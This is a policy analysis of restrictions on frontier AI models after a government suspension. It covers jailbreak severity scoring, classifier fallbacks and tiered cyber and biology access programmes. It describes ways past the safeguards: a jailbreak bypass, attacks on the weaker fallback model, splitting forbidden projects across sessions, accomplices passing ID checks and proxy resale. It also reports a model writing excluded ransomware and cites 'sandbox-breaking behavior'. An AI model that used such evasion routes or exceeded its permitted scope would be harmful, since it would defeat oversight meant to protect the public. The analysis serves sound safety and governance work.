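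- Anthropic will promptly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the safeguards it builds in response, and send its threat reports before publishing them.
- Anthropic will provide staff and computing power for joint security research, and work with other developers on a shared voluntary standard.

Only the classifier addressed the fault that had triggered the suspension. The 99% figure covers one technique and doesn't show how well Fable would resist the next one. If Anthropic is right that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, the new classifier mostly inconveniences defenders. Moussouris had warned of this during the shutdown, saying in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* that nobody could block the behaviour without making models worse at finding bugs and testing repairs.

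According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards from both before and after the halt and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the order. The promises of early access and faster warnings may have mattered more to officials, since they addressed the complaint that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously. Lutnick did not publish a standard that another company could use to tell when its model might return.

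On 9 July, more than a week after Lutnick withdrew the controls, only a narrow set of American organisations had access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on adding others.

The episode is a limited precedent for resuming AI development. The government's recall of two products already on sale lasted under three weeks, and it did not stop Anthropic from training models or selling its older ones. Anthropic had time to write a patch, but three weeks is too short to test whether restrictions would survive leaks, copying or stronger open-weight rivals. Bove observes that the return largely restored the arrangement from before the order, with Mythos for selected users and Fable for everyone else.

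### A scale for jailbreak severity

Part of the trouble in June was that the two sides had no common way to say how bad a jailbreak was. After Fable's return, Anthropic published a draft scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores for four things:

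- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Assessors may not lower this level, but they may raise it, for instance if the developer has no quick fix or if a single output is dangerous enough by itself. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the scale. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many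 kinds of attack is a CJS-4, while a simple database attack copied from common tutorials is a CJS-0.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass is a CJS-0, because freely available models could do everything it unlocked. But if an assessor thought Fable had given attackers even a slight advantage, the other scores would count too. The technique seems to have needed little more than ordinary requests, so it would score highly for ease. It found several vulnerabilities, so its breadth would probably be above zero. Discoverability is less clear, because Amazon reported the technique privately but other people could easily have stumbled on something similar. A small disagreement about capability gain could therefore move the bypass from the bottom of the scale to near the middle.

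The draft gives a lot of weight to the question on which Anthropic and the government disagreed most, and it follows Anthropic's argument that a jailbreak is harmless if other models can already do the same. This is a reasonable way to judge a single output, but it would not have settled the government's worry about what else might get through. It also means that ratings fall as other models improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find the flaw before anyone else could would have been rated severe, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

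In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the same general approach and proposed its own jailbreak ratings, based on capability gain, scope and ease of use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). An agreed scale would make the next argument over a jailbreak more precise, though a government would still have to decide which level justifies a suspension.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

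On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the initial release and that OpenAI had shared the customers' names with the government. According to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026), officials approved access customer by customer. The June executive order on AI had described government review before release as voluntary.

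Nobody had reported a bypass of Sol's safeguards. OpenAI rated the model below its "Critical" threshold for hacking because, in tests on Chromium and Firefox, Sol had found bugs and parts of an attack but had not built a complete attack by itself. However, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking test. This fits the official's statement to Axios two weeks earlier that any model at the Mythos level would have to go through the administration before release.

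CAISI evaluated Sol while OpenAI's technical staff answered its questions in Washington, and the public release began on 9 July, Quartz (2026) reported. This restriction was much less disruptive than the order against Anthropic, because no existing customer lost a tool and a short list of approved organisations made it unnecessary to check every user's nationality. But officials had now chosen a company's customers without publishing criteria. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained of "No law. No process. No oversight", Matt O'Brien reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

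In July, FAR.AI, an outside research organisation, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, but that an attacker could break those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. FAR.AI tested Fable only after its return, so the result cannot show how much the new classifier helped.

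## Limiting a model to permitted domains

When Fable returned in July, everyone could use it again, but some kinds of work were restricted. A *domain limit* lets customers use a model in some fields but not others. Developers enforce these limits with software that intercepts requests in the restricted fields, and with contracts under which they loosen the software's restrictions for approved customers. Premise 3 of the argument for resuming, that a developer can restrict a closed model to permitted uses, depends on both the software and the contracts.

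### Classifiers and the fallback model

When one of Fable's classifiers fires, the system notifies the user and passes the request to a weaker model, the *fallback*. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The fallback can still answer a student's innocent question competently, but it gives an attacker only what an older product already offered.

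Anthropic designed the hacking classifier to catch exploit writing and other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving from one compromised machine to the next. With the classifiers set to block outright, Fable made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests, though nobody in those tests was trying to get around the safeguards. Anthropic's earlier biology classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. For Fable, Anthropic widened the block to most of biology and chemistry because it worried about well-funded groups doing risky research and because its models had become better at practical scientific work.

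A fallback becomes less safe as the weaker models used for it improve. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page reports that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 67.6% on a hacking test, CyScenarioBench. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released only to vetted customers in September, scored 61.7%. So by October, a model in Anthropic's ordinary product line had outscored one the company considered too dangerous for general use, and Opus 5.5 would be a poor fallback without strong safeguards of its own. Anthropic may have anticipated this problem, since Fable 5.1 sent biology requests to the newer Opus 5 but still sent hacking requests to Opus 4.8. But the longer Anthropic keeps an old fallback, the worse it serves harmless users whose requests are sent there.

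The weaker model may also be easier to attack. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 was against the fallback model.

Fable launched with one more restricted domain, the development of advanced AI, and users could not see when this limit applied. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the safeguards would make Fable less effective, for example by altering the user's prompt or steering the model's internal activity, rather than switch to another model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Hiding the limit makes it harder for attackers to learn which wordings get through. But honest users also cannot tell when an answer has been deliberately weakened, and this harm seems to outweigh the benefit in any field where people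 act on the answers.

### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful. Its classifiers block the ambiguous and harmful requests. They also block a band of probably benign requests, which Anthropic calls the *safety margin*.

Fable answers a request for a faster way to sort a list of customers because it is clearly harmless. A question about why a program crashes when someone types in a very long name is almost always ordinary debugging, but a crash on long input is also a classic sign of an exploitable flaw, so a classifier with a wide margin might send the question to the weaker model. A list of a program's security flaws would be useful to both its owner and an attacker, and Fable 5 treated requests for such lists as ambiguous and blocked them. If a user asks for several flaws combined into a working attack, the classifier blocks the request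 as harmful.

Blocking the second request makes sense only because classifiers make mistakes. A harmful request in mild language can look much like the debugging question, so a stricter setting catches more disguised requests. It also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because if clever wording gets a request only slightly past the classifier, the answer Fable would normally have blocked is probably harmless. Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable reported by 30 June in this minor category, including the June bypass. Narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, are more serious, and universal ones are worse still.

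When misuse is rare, most of the people a classifier stops will be innocent, even if it is very accurate. In a hypothetical example, one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it would flag 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of its alarms would be false.

Anthropic set a much wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that the alternative to blocking so much biology was to hold the model back for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. This is a fair argument for using broad domain limits to resume early after a halt, provided the developer narrows them later.

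### Tests of the classifiers

The fallback rate, under 5% of sessions at launch, measures inconvenience to users. The evidence on security comes from attempts to break the safeguards. One outside partner sent Fable single-message requests for help with planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Anthropic reports that Fable complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. In an internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task and could rewind or start again whenever the classifiers blocked it. Fable resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models, though most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server.

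The bounty programme's participants found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, but how reassuring that is depends on their skill and motivation. A criminal group or an intelligence agency could also spend far longer. AISI's partial success is more worrying because it came in a brief testing window, and a real attacker would have no deadline.

Before releasing Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations and automated attacks from the security company Gray Swan. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, neither the tests nor the attacks produced evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This result does not rule out less serious ones. Anthropic says it aims to make the remaining jailbreaks so slow and expensive that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale, rather than to block every one, so the classifiers depend on good monitoring.

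### How the limits have loosened

Anthropic tightened the hacking classifier in response to the June bypass, then spent the rest of the year relaxing its limits. On 7 August it announced a new biology classifier that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The classifier learns from written rules that Anthropic calls its constitution. Staff rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable could then interpret lab results, discuss symptoms and teach biology. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use it for their work.

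The hacking limits changed on 1 September. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, but the classifiers still divert requests to write exploits, carry out penetration tests (authorised mock attacks) or scan compiled programs for flaws. Anthropic told users of its programming tool, Claude Code, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Fable 5.2 followed in November and blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before.

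A classifier may intervene less often because it has become more accurate or because the developer has decided to permit more. Both happened in September, since Anthropic attributes part of the improvement to allowing searches for vulnerabilities. None of these percentages measures how many harmful requests get through, which is the number a government would most need when deciding whether a restriction is good enough.

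### Different limits for different customers

Because the safeguards for each field are separate, Anthropic can lift some and keep the rest. Glasswing members received Mythos 5 without the hacking safeguards. Anthropic planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for biologists but keep the hacking ones.

These arrangements have become two programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in either field to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers of access, which in October replaced a single level:

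| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking whether suspected flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, building attack tools and exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 |

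Applicants for the higher tiers must provide more proof, and the US government helps review applications for Specialized Access. At every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system so that nobody can use it), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent, though this rule will not catch people who hide their intent.

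Software can enforce some of these terms. In Anthropic's developer console, for example, an administrator assigns the access to a workspace, and if the organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the access until it is back within the limit. But software cannot easily establish that a penetration test is authorised. The user gives Claude a network to attack and perhaps a letter of permission, which anyone could forge. This part of the licence therefore relies on users' honesty and on Anthropic discovering violations afterwards, when the contract lets it withdraw access.

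Reselling also creates a difficulty, because the person who benefits may not be the person Anthropic has checked. By default, customers may use their access only on their own code, products and infrastructure, or for independent research into flaws. A security firm that wants to serve clients needs separate approval for each service or product. In a *managed service*, the firm's staff operate Claude and review the finished work before the client receives it. In a *constrained product*, clients use a defensive tool built on Claude but cannot direct the model. Clients never see Claude's raw output in either case. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let clients prompt the model themselves.

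These rules prevent other people from getting unchecked access to the model through a verified firm. A dishonest client could still hire the firm to test someone else's system, so the firm has to check ownership before it starts.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has a similar arrangement for biology, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. Selected institutions receive more detailed answers on subjects with both helpful and harmful uses, but the models still block help with weapons. When selecting institutions, OpenAI considers their safety and security controls and what they want to do. Applicants need an existing service agreement and apply through their account representative, which probably favours large companies and universities over small laboratories. OpenAI describes no tiers or user limits, so outsiders can learn less about what the programme permits than about what Anthropic's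 cybersecurity programme permits.

OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities. In Anthropic's comparison, a model named GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on CyScenarioBench, against 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. Each company's score comes from a different set of tasks, so the two are only roughly comparable.

The same comparison has no hacking score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The exact terms of a domain limit hardly matter if a model's safeguards are as easy to break as those FAR.AI tested on Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro.

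### Repairing a flaw and exploiting it

A domain limit is easiest to apply when the permitted and forbidden work have little in common. A developer can let accountants use a model while blocking virology, because accountants rarely need virology. The limit is harder to apply when helpful and harmful work belong to the same field.

A programmer repairing a security flaw finds the faulty code, confirms that the fault is real, writes a correction and tests it. An attacker also finds and confirms the fault, then develops a reliable exploit. Confirming a flaw often means writing an input that triggers it, and that input may already be most of an exploit. The correction can also help an attacker, who can compare the old and new versions to see what was wrong.

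Anthropic has moved its boundary along this sequence. In June, Fable was not allowed to search for vulnerabilities. In September, Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to find flaws but not exploit them, which gave everyone much of what the June bypass had unlocked. The original limit may have been too strict, or the sensible place for a limit may change as rival models improve and defenders catch up. Either way, a law that set the boundary where it was in June would have been out of date by autumn.

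The limit on scanning compiled programs may be an attempt to infer who is asking. Software owners usually have the readable source code, while outsiders often have only the compiled version. But attackers can read the source code of open-source software, and a hospital may have good reason to inspect a program it bought without the source.

### Gene therapy and dangerous viruses

Biology has the same problem with higher stakes. Many gene therapies use adeno-associated viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells. Anthropic used unpublished designs from the company Dyno Therapeutics to test whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of such a virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, did better than specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Shell assembly is the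 simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result falls well short of designing a pathogen, but it suggests that useful and harmful abilities are developing together.

A licence that treats "virus design" as a single domain would have to admit both kinds of project or exclude both. A developer could instead permit work on particular viruses and prohibit work on a list of pathogens. That would stop direct requests, but someone might learn a technique on a permitted virus and apply it to a prohibited one. It would also obstruct useful work on the listed pathogens. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom.

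The danger has already arisen in practice. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked misuse of its models that could have supported biological weapons, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026).

### Harmful projects in harmless pieces

A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss a plan spread across many. Someone could divide a forbidden project into parts that resemble ordinary work, request them in separate sessions and combine the answers elsewhere. They could also exploit the fallback by having Fable do the difficult parts that look innocent and the weaker model do the easier parts that look suspicious.

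Dividing a project takes skill, because the person has to know which parts matter, how they fit together and whether the result is right. A beginner would want the model to provide much of that expertise. Dividing the project also loses some of Fable's advantage over weaker models, which Anthropic says is largest on long and complex tasks. The method therefore probably helps an experienced team more than a lone amateur. This is only partly reassuring, because US intelligence agencies believe several states have active chemical or biological weapons programmes, and those states have experienced teams.

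A wider safety margin would catch more of the pieces but also more legitimate work. Without one, the developer has to connect requests across sessions and accounts, which is a task for monitoring.

### The cost to legitimate researchers

Soon after Fable's launch, security researchers complained that simple tasks such as analysing code set off the filters, according to the French article *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, called the safeguards overeager and not especially precise. paddo recalls that when Fable returned in July, users insisted it had become less intelligent. An outside tester found that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

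In Anthropic's September results, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two models are identical apart from their safeguards, and paddo notes that the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. Opus 5, a cheaper model, scored 52.3%, so the safeguards removed more than half of the lead Fable would otherwise have had over it. In November, Fable 5.2 trailed Mythos 5.2 by only 0.7 points on a test of scientific computing. The smaller gap is consistent with more precise classifiers, but the two tests are too different to prove that the safeguards now reduce performance less.

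Averages like these do not show the loss to biologists. In September, Anthropic reported that nearly 50% of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to 12 chosen targets worked in the laboratory, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. Designing such proteins is a first step towards many drugs, but Fable's limits on molecular design kept most scientists from using this ability. Days before that report, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) had offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to researchers around the world, when Fable still could not do professional biology.

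Losing a few months of research is reasonable if it avoids even a small chance of a catastrophic pathogen. The harm is greater if the restriction lasts for years, or if exceptions go mainly to well-connected institutions. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organisations, so a vaccine laboratory elsewhere had to use a weaker model even if it had good reasons for wanting the stronger one. Anthropic also warns that approved customers in every tier of its cybersecurity programme may still find permitted work blocked.

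## Verifying who the customers are

Anthropic and OpenAI lift their domain limits for approved customers, so they need a way to decide whom to approve. *Customer verification* means checking who a customer is, and whether their stated purpose is genuine, before granting access. If an applicant claims to be Ana Costa, a tester at a small security firm, the developer needs to check that the applicant is Costa, that the firm really tests security for a living, and, months later, that the person using the account is still Costa and not a colleague or a thief. A passport helps establish her identity, but it doesn't show what the firm does or stop someone else from using her account.

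### How banks check their customers

Banks have faced a similar problem for decades. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act and the PATRIOT Act made banks liable for what criminal customers did with their money, and deliberate ignorance was no defense. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) compares customer verification for AI models with the *know-your-customer* rules that banks follow. A bank confirms that each account has a real identity behind it. It then learns what activity is normal for that customer so that it can spot abnormal activity, and it examines riskier customers more deeply and more often.

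The parallel with banking works well for identity checks and for the extra scrutiny of people who attack systems for a living, but it is weaker for the customer's normal activity. A bank knows roughly how much cash a bakery should deposit, so it can spot unusual deposits. Helton treats Anthropic's blocking of suspicious commands as the equivalent, but a classifier mainly evaluates the request itself, not whether it is unusual for that customer.

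The record of these rules in finance is not very encouraging. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and asked thousands of firms around the world to set up companies for them. International standards require such firms to identify their clients. Nearly half of the replies contained no request for proper identification, and 22% contained no request for identity documents of any kind. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States over failures that let three networks move more than $670 million through its accounts. One network used accounts in other people's names and gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system.

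These figures suggest that checks fail when the firm doing them would rather have the business. They do not prove that the rules are useless, because nobody can count the criminals who were deterred from trying to open an account. AI developers have the same conflict of interest, since every organisation they approve is a paying customer. They may also have fewer chances to correct a mistake, because a money launderer has to keep using an account, while someone who wants one dangerous answer might need only one successful session.

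### What Anthropic asks for

The Cyber Verification Program is the most detailed example of customer verification for a restricted model. An individual applicant needs a physical photo ID, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie taken with a phone. An organisation has to provide its legal name, address and business registration number as well. An outside company, Persona, runs the identity checks on Claude users, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*. The remaining requirements depend on the tier. In early December 2026 they were:

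| Tier | Evidence about the work | Security controls the organisation confirms | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | A description of the work | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced every seven days | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Proof of professional testing, such as an accreditation | Also login methods that resist phishing, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | Two weeks |
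| Specialized Access | Authority to test critical systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow | Also single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection | None |

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. This preference makes it harder to invent a career, though Anthropic still has to confirm that the applicant is the person or firm in the registry.

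The access keys are long passwords that let a program use the model, and anyone who copies a key can use the model too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who used a stolen AI key for about three weeks. Replacing keys every seven days would have cut that to a week at most. But a week is still plenty of time. In another break-in, attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access. Customers who use the two higher tiers through its developer console already have to turn keys off.

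The user limits on the two higher tiers also restrict who can be a user. A company may add only members of the team it named in its application, and every administrator counts towards the limit. Defense Access is looser, and on the Team plan it applies to every user, including those who do no security work. In that case, Anthropic has verified the organisation and the applicant, but it relies on the organisation to know everyone else.

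The US officials who help review applications for Specialized Access may know things Anthropic cannot find out, such as a company's ties to a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that existing members of that programme will move into Specialized Access.

### A bug hunter and a testing firm apply

An independent bug hunter looks for flaws in companies' software and collects rewards, or *bounties*, for reporting them. To get Defense Access, she signs in with a paid personal account, shows her passport, takes a selfie if asked, describes her work and accepts the terms. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. If approved, she can use Claude Mythos to check whether a suspected flaw is real. She cannot get Red Team Access, the tier that covers exploit development, however good her record is, because individuals cannot apply for it.

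Registering a company might get her further. Anthropic accepts any one of several kinds of proof from a testing firm, including a recent credit in the firm's name for a flaw listed in CVE, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. If she reported her next flaw through her company, she would seem to meet this condition, though Anthropic does not guarantee approval. Without such proof, a one-person company could not qualify, because a small firm must then employ at least two testers with professional certificates. It must also have been in business for at least a year, publish information about its services and supply a recent contract, report or client reference.

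A CVE credit is good evidence that someone can find flaws, but it doesn't reliably show what they do with the other flaws they find. Anthropic's misuse report describes an attacker who claimed to have collected genuine bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. If that claim is true, even a real record of helping companies does not show that an applicant is honest.

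An established penetration-testing firm needs only one recognised accreditation as evidence. An administrator applies from a business account, and the firm confirms that it has the required security controls. Because of high demand, approval is taking longer than Anthropic's two-week target, but the firm can use Defense Access in the meantime if it qualifies. The firm needs a separate approval to work for clients, which takes about another week, so it should expect to wait at least three weeks before using its new access on client work.

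If Anthropic rejects either applicant, they can try again after seven days. This is fair to someone who sent the wrong document, but it also gives a dishonest applicant another chance to work out which evidence will pass.

### OpenAI's checks and the schemes for biologists

Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme for security work, has two levels, Blue and Red. Individuals go through a government ID check and know-your-customer screening, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 October, OpenAI has also required them to own a hardware security key, a small device that holds a login secret nobody can copy off it. When the user registers a new key, OpenAI checks signed information from the device about which model of key it is. If the user turns off the stronger login settings, OpenAI can withdraw its approval, and the user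 has to verify their identity again.

Of the measures in the two programmes, this is probably the best protection against a thief using an approved account remotely, and OpenAI can verify it without relying on the customer's word. The measure cannot stop an approved person from lending the key to a friend. For its most specialised hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts requests only from approved network addresses, which makes lending harder.

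Anthropic developed the Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by August. Separately, it verifies the heads of academic and nonprofit laboratories for its science subscriptions, then lets them add their own researchers. That is reasonable for subscriptions that keep the usual biology limits. But if a programme for the strongest models worked the same way, a professor could add a student whom nobody else had checked.

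OpenAI puts more of the responsibility on the institution. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires the applicant to have a verifiable identity, a verifiable affiliation and the authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. The institution must name someone to handle insider threats and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. False information on the form counts as a serious breach of contract. The mission requirement would catch a dairy company that wanted to study poxviruses, but not a military laboratory whose mission is itself dangerous.

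### Getting past the checks

A live selfie makes it harder for a criminal to use a stolen passport, because the criminal's face has to match the photograph. It does not help when the passport's real owner is in on the scheme. Like the people who lent their names to launderers who used TD Bank, an accomplice can pass every identity check under their own name and then hand over the account or pass on the model's answers.

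The checks can also go wrong. OpenAI discovered a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again. A fault like this can let the wrong people in until someone notices, and fixing it disrupts honest customers.

Anthropic's early reviews were quick and perhaps too light. Helton applied in April 2026, when the programme had a single level of access, and was approved a few days later. AppSec Santa (2026), a software security website, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. Quick approval of a qualified person is not a fault, and neither account shows how many unsuitable applicants Anthropic turned away. Helton's more serious complaint is that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, even though the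 approval explicitly excluded it. Anthropic had correctly identified a security professional but failed to enforce the terms of the approval. Anthropic now asks for much more evidence about applicants under its current tiers, but that would not have fixed this problem.

Anthropic also depends on organisations to describe their own security truthfully. Its software can confirm that a customer has turned off access keys, but it is much harder to confirm from outside that the customer has run background checks on staff. A careless firm might also overestimate its own controls. OpenAI's 24-hour reporting rule has a similar weakness, because an institution can report only the misuse it has noticed. Contract terms like these make customers more careful and give the developer grounds for cutting them off, but an independent audit would be better evidence that the controls exist.

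Resellers add another layer of people to check. If a reseller verifies its own customers, the developer's screening can be no stronger than the reseller's. Anthropic avoids some of this problem by having customers of outside platforms that run on Claude link their accounts and apply through Anthropic's own portal. The customer's identity matters less for products that return only finished results. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can steer the model. This seems right, and it means many defenders could benefit from Mythos through results-only products without Anthropic having to judge whether each defender is trustworthy. These products do not help the people who most need verification, whose work requires giving the model instructions. They also do not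 stop an approved customer from quietly selling access through a proxy network, which relays other people's requests through accounts that look legitimate.

### Privacy, exclusion and delay

To get a less restricted model, a security researcher has to give an AI company or its contractor a copy of an identity document, often along with a photo of their face. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance of their work in return for fewer filters. Some have good reasons to refuse. A researcher who exposes government spyware, for example, may not want any company to have a file linking their legal name to that work.

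Forrester expects some users to respond to identity checks by switching to suppliers that don't require them, or by running models on their own computers. That would weaken the case for verification, because the developer can neither monitor nor identify people who switch to open-weight models. They may include many honest people who value their privacy.

The evidence requirements favour established organisations. A company's own attack team can use an annual report, a recognised security certificate or a paid bounty scheme that has run for at least a year to prove that the company has a serious security programme. Large companies tend to have these already, while a talented newcomer may have none. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that competitive advantage in security used to come mainly from talent, data and infrastructure, but now also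 depends on access to models. A rejected firm is therefore at a disadvantage to competitors that have been approved.

Foreign researchers may have even less choice. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. A researcher in an excluded country could have an excellent record but no way to present it. To get into Anthropic's top tier, a foreign electricity company would also have to satisfy the US government, whose interests may differ from those of the company's own country. Excluding some countries can be justified when their governments run weapons programmes, but it does not assess the individual applicant.

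Delay is the easiest of these drawbacks to defend. Anthropic's two-day target applies to the tier that covers responding to attacks, where speed matters most, and companies usually plan penetration tests in advance. The open-ended reviews for Specialized Access are harder on applicants, but a mistaken approval could help someone attack a power grid. Anthropic could reduce the harm from delays by approving organisations before they need access, if it has enough reviewers.

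### What a check can show about intent

Anthropic banned the accounts of the scientists behind the possible biological-weapons work it reported blocking in September. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (Volz) reports that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate. One scientist had asked Claude in May for help with a grant application. The proposed experiments would have engineered mutations in chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, to make it more harmful as it repeatedly infected live animals. Such research can lead to vaccines but can also produce a more dangerous virus.

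Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes Anthropic calling the users "working scientists" and adding, "We do not assert that they intended harm". An ID check would have confirmed their names and an employer check that they did biology, but neither would have revealed what they meant to do with the results.

Knowing who the scientists were still helped. Anthropic was more worried about the chikungunya project because it could tell that the work was meant for a military research institute. An affiliation can therefore be evidence about intent, though it falls well short of proof. The scientists had also got around Anthropic's blocks on certain regions, so reliable verification might have kept them out, but by enforcing a rule about location rather than by detecting a bad motive. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense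 who reviewed the findings, wants to restrict AI tools with this level of biological ability to trusted researchers. That would help much more if "trusted" meant that someone independent supervises the laboratory than if it meant only that the researcher has a genuine job.

Verification can be useful even if it doesn't predict how anyone will behave. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the company's checks will not prevent all misuse, and presents them as an addition to its other safeguards. Forrester expects identity checks to deter some attackers and make it easier to connect activity to a person. Someone who has given a developer a passport and a selfie knows that investigators could trace an attack back to them. A ban is also harder to evade, because opening another account requires another identity, not just another email address.

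How much this deters people depends on what they have to lose. An employed penetration tester risks a career and possibly prison. A criminal whose government will not extradite him risks much less, and a scientist at a state weapons laboratory may be doing what the state wants. Deterrence also does little against a thief using somebody else's account. Soon after OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations, the analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that criminals would take over a machine that was already logged in. Litan recommended looking for abnormal behaviour in each account instead of relying on the login.

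Anthropic's misuse report for December 2025 to August 2026 offers a little evidence that the restrictions as a whole are working. Only one of its cases, which was distillation, involved Fable or Mythos models. But Mythos had few customers then, Fable had strong classifiers, and the report could include only misuse that Anthropic had detected. Verification may have helped, but the report cannot show how much.

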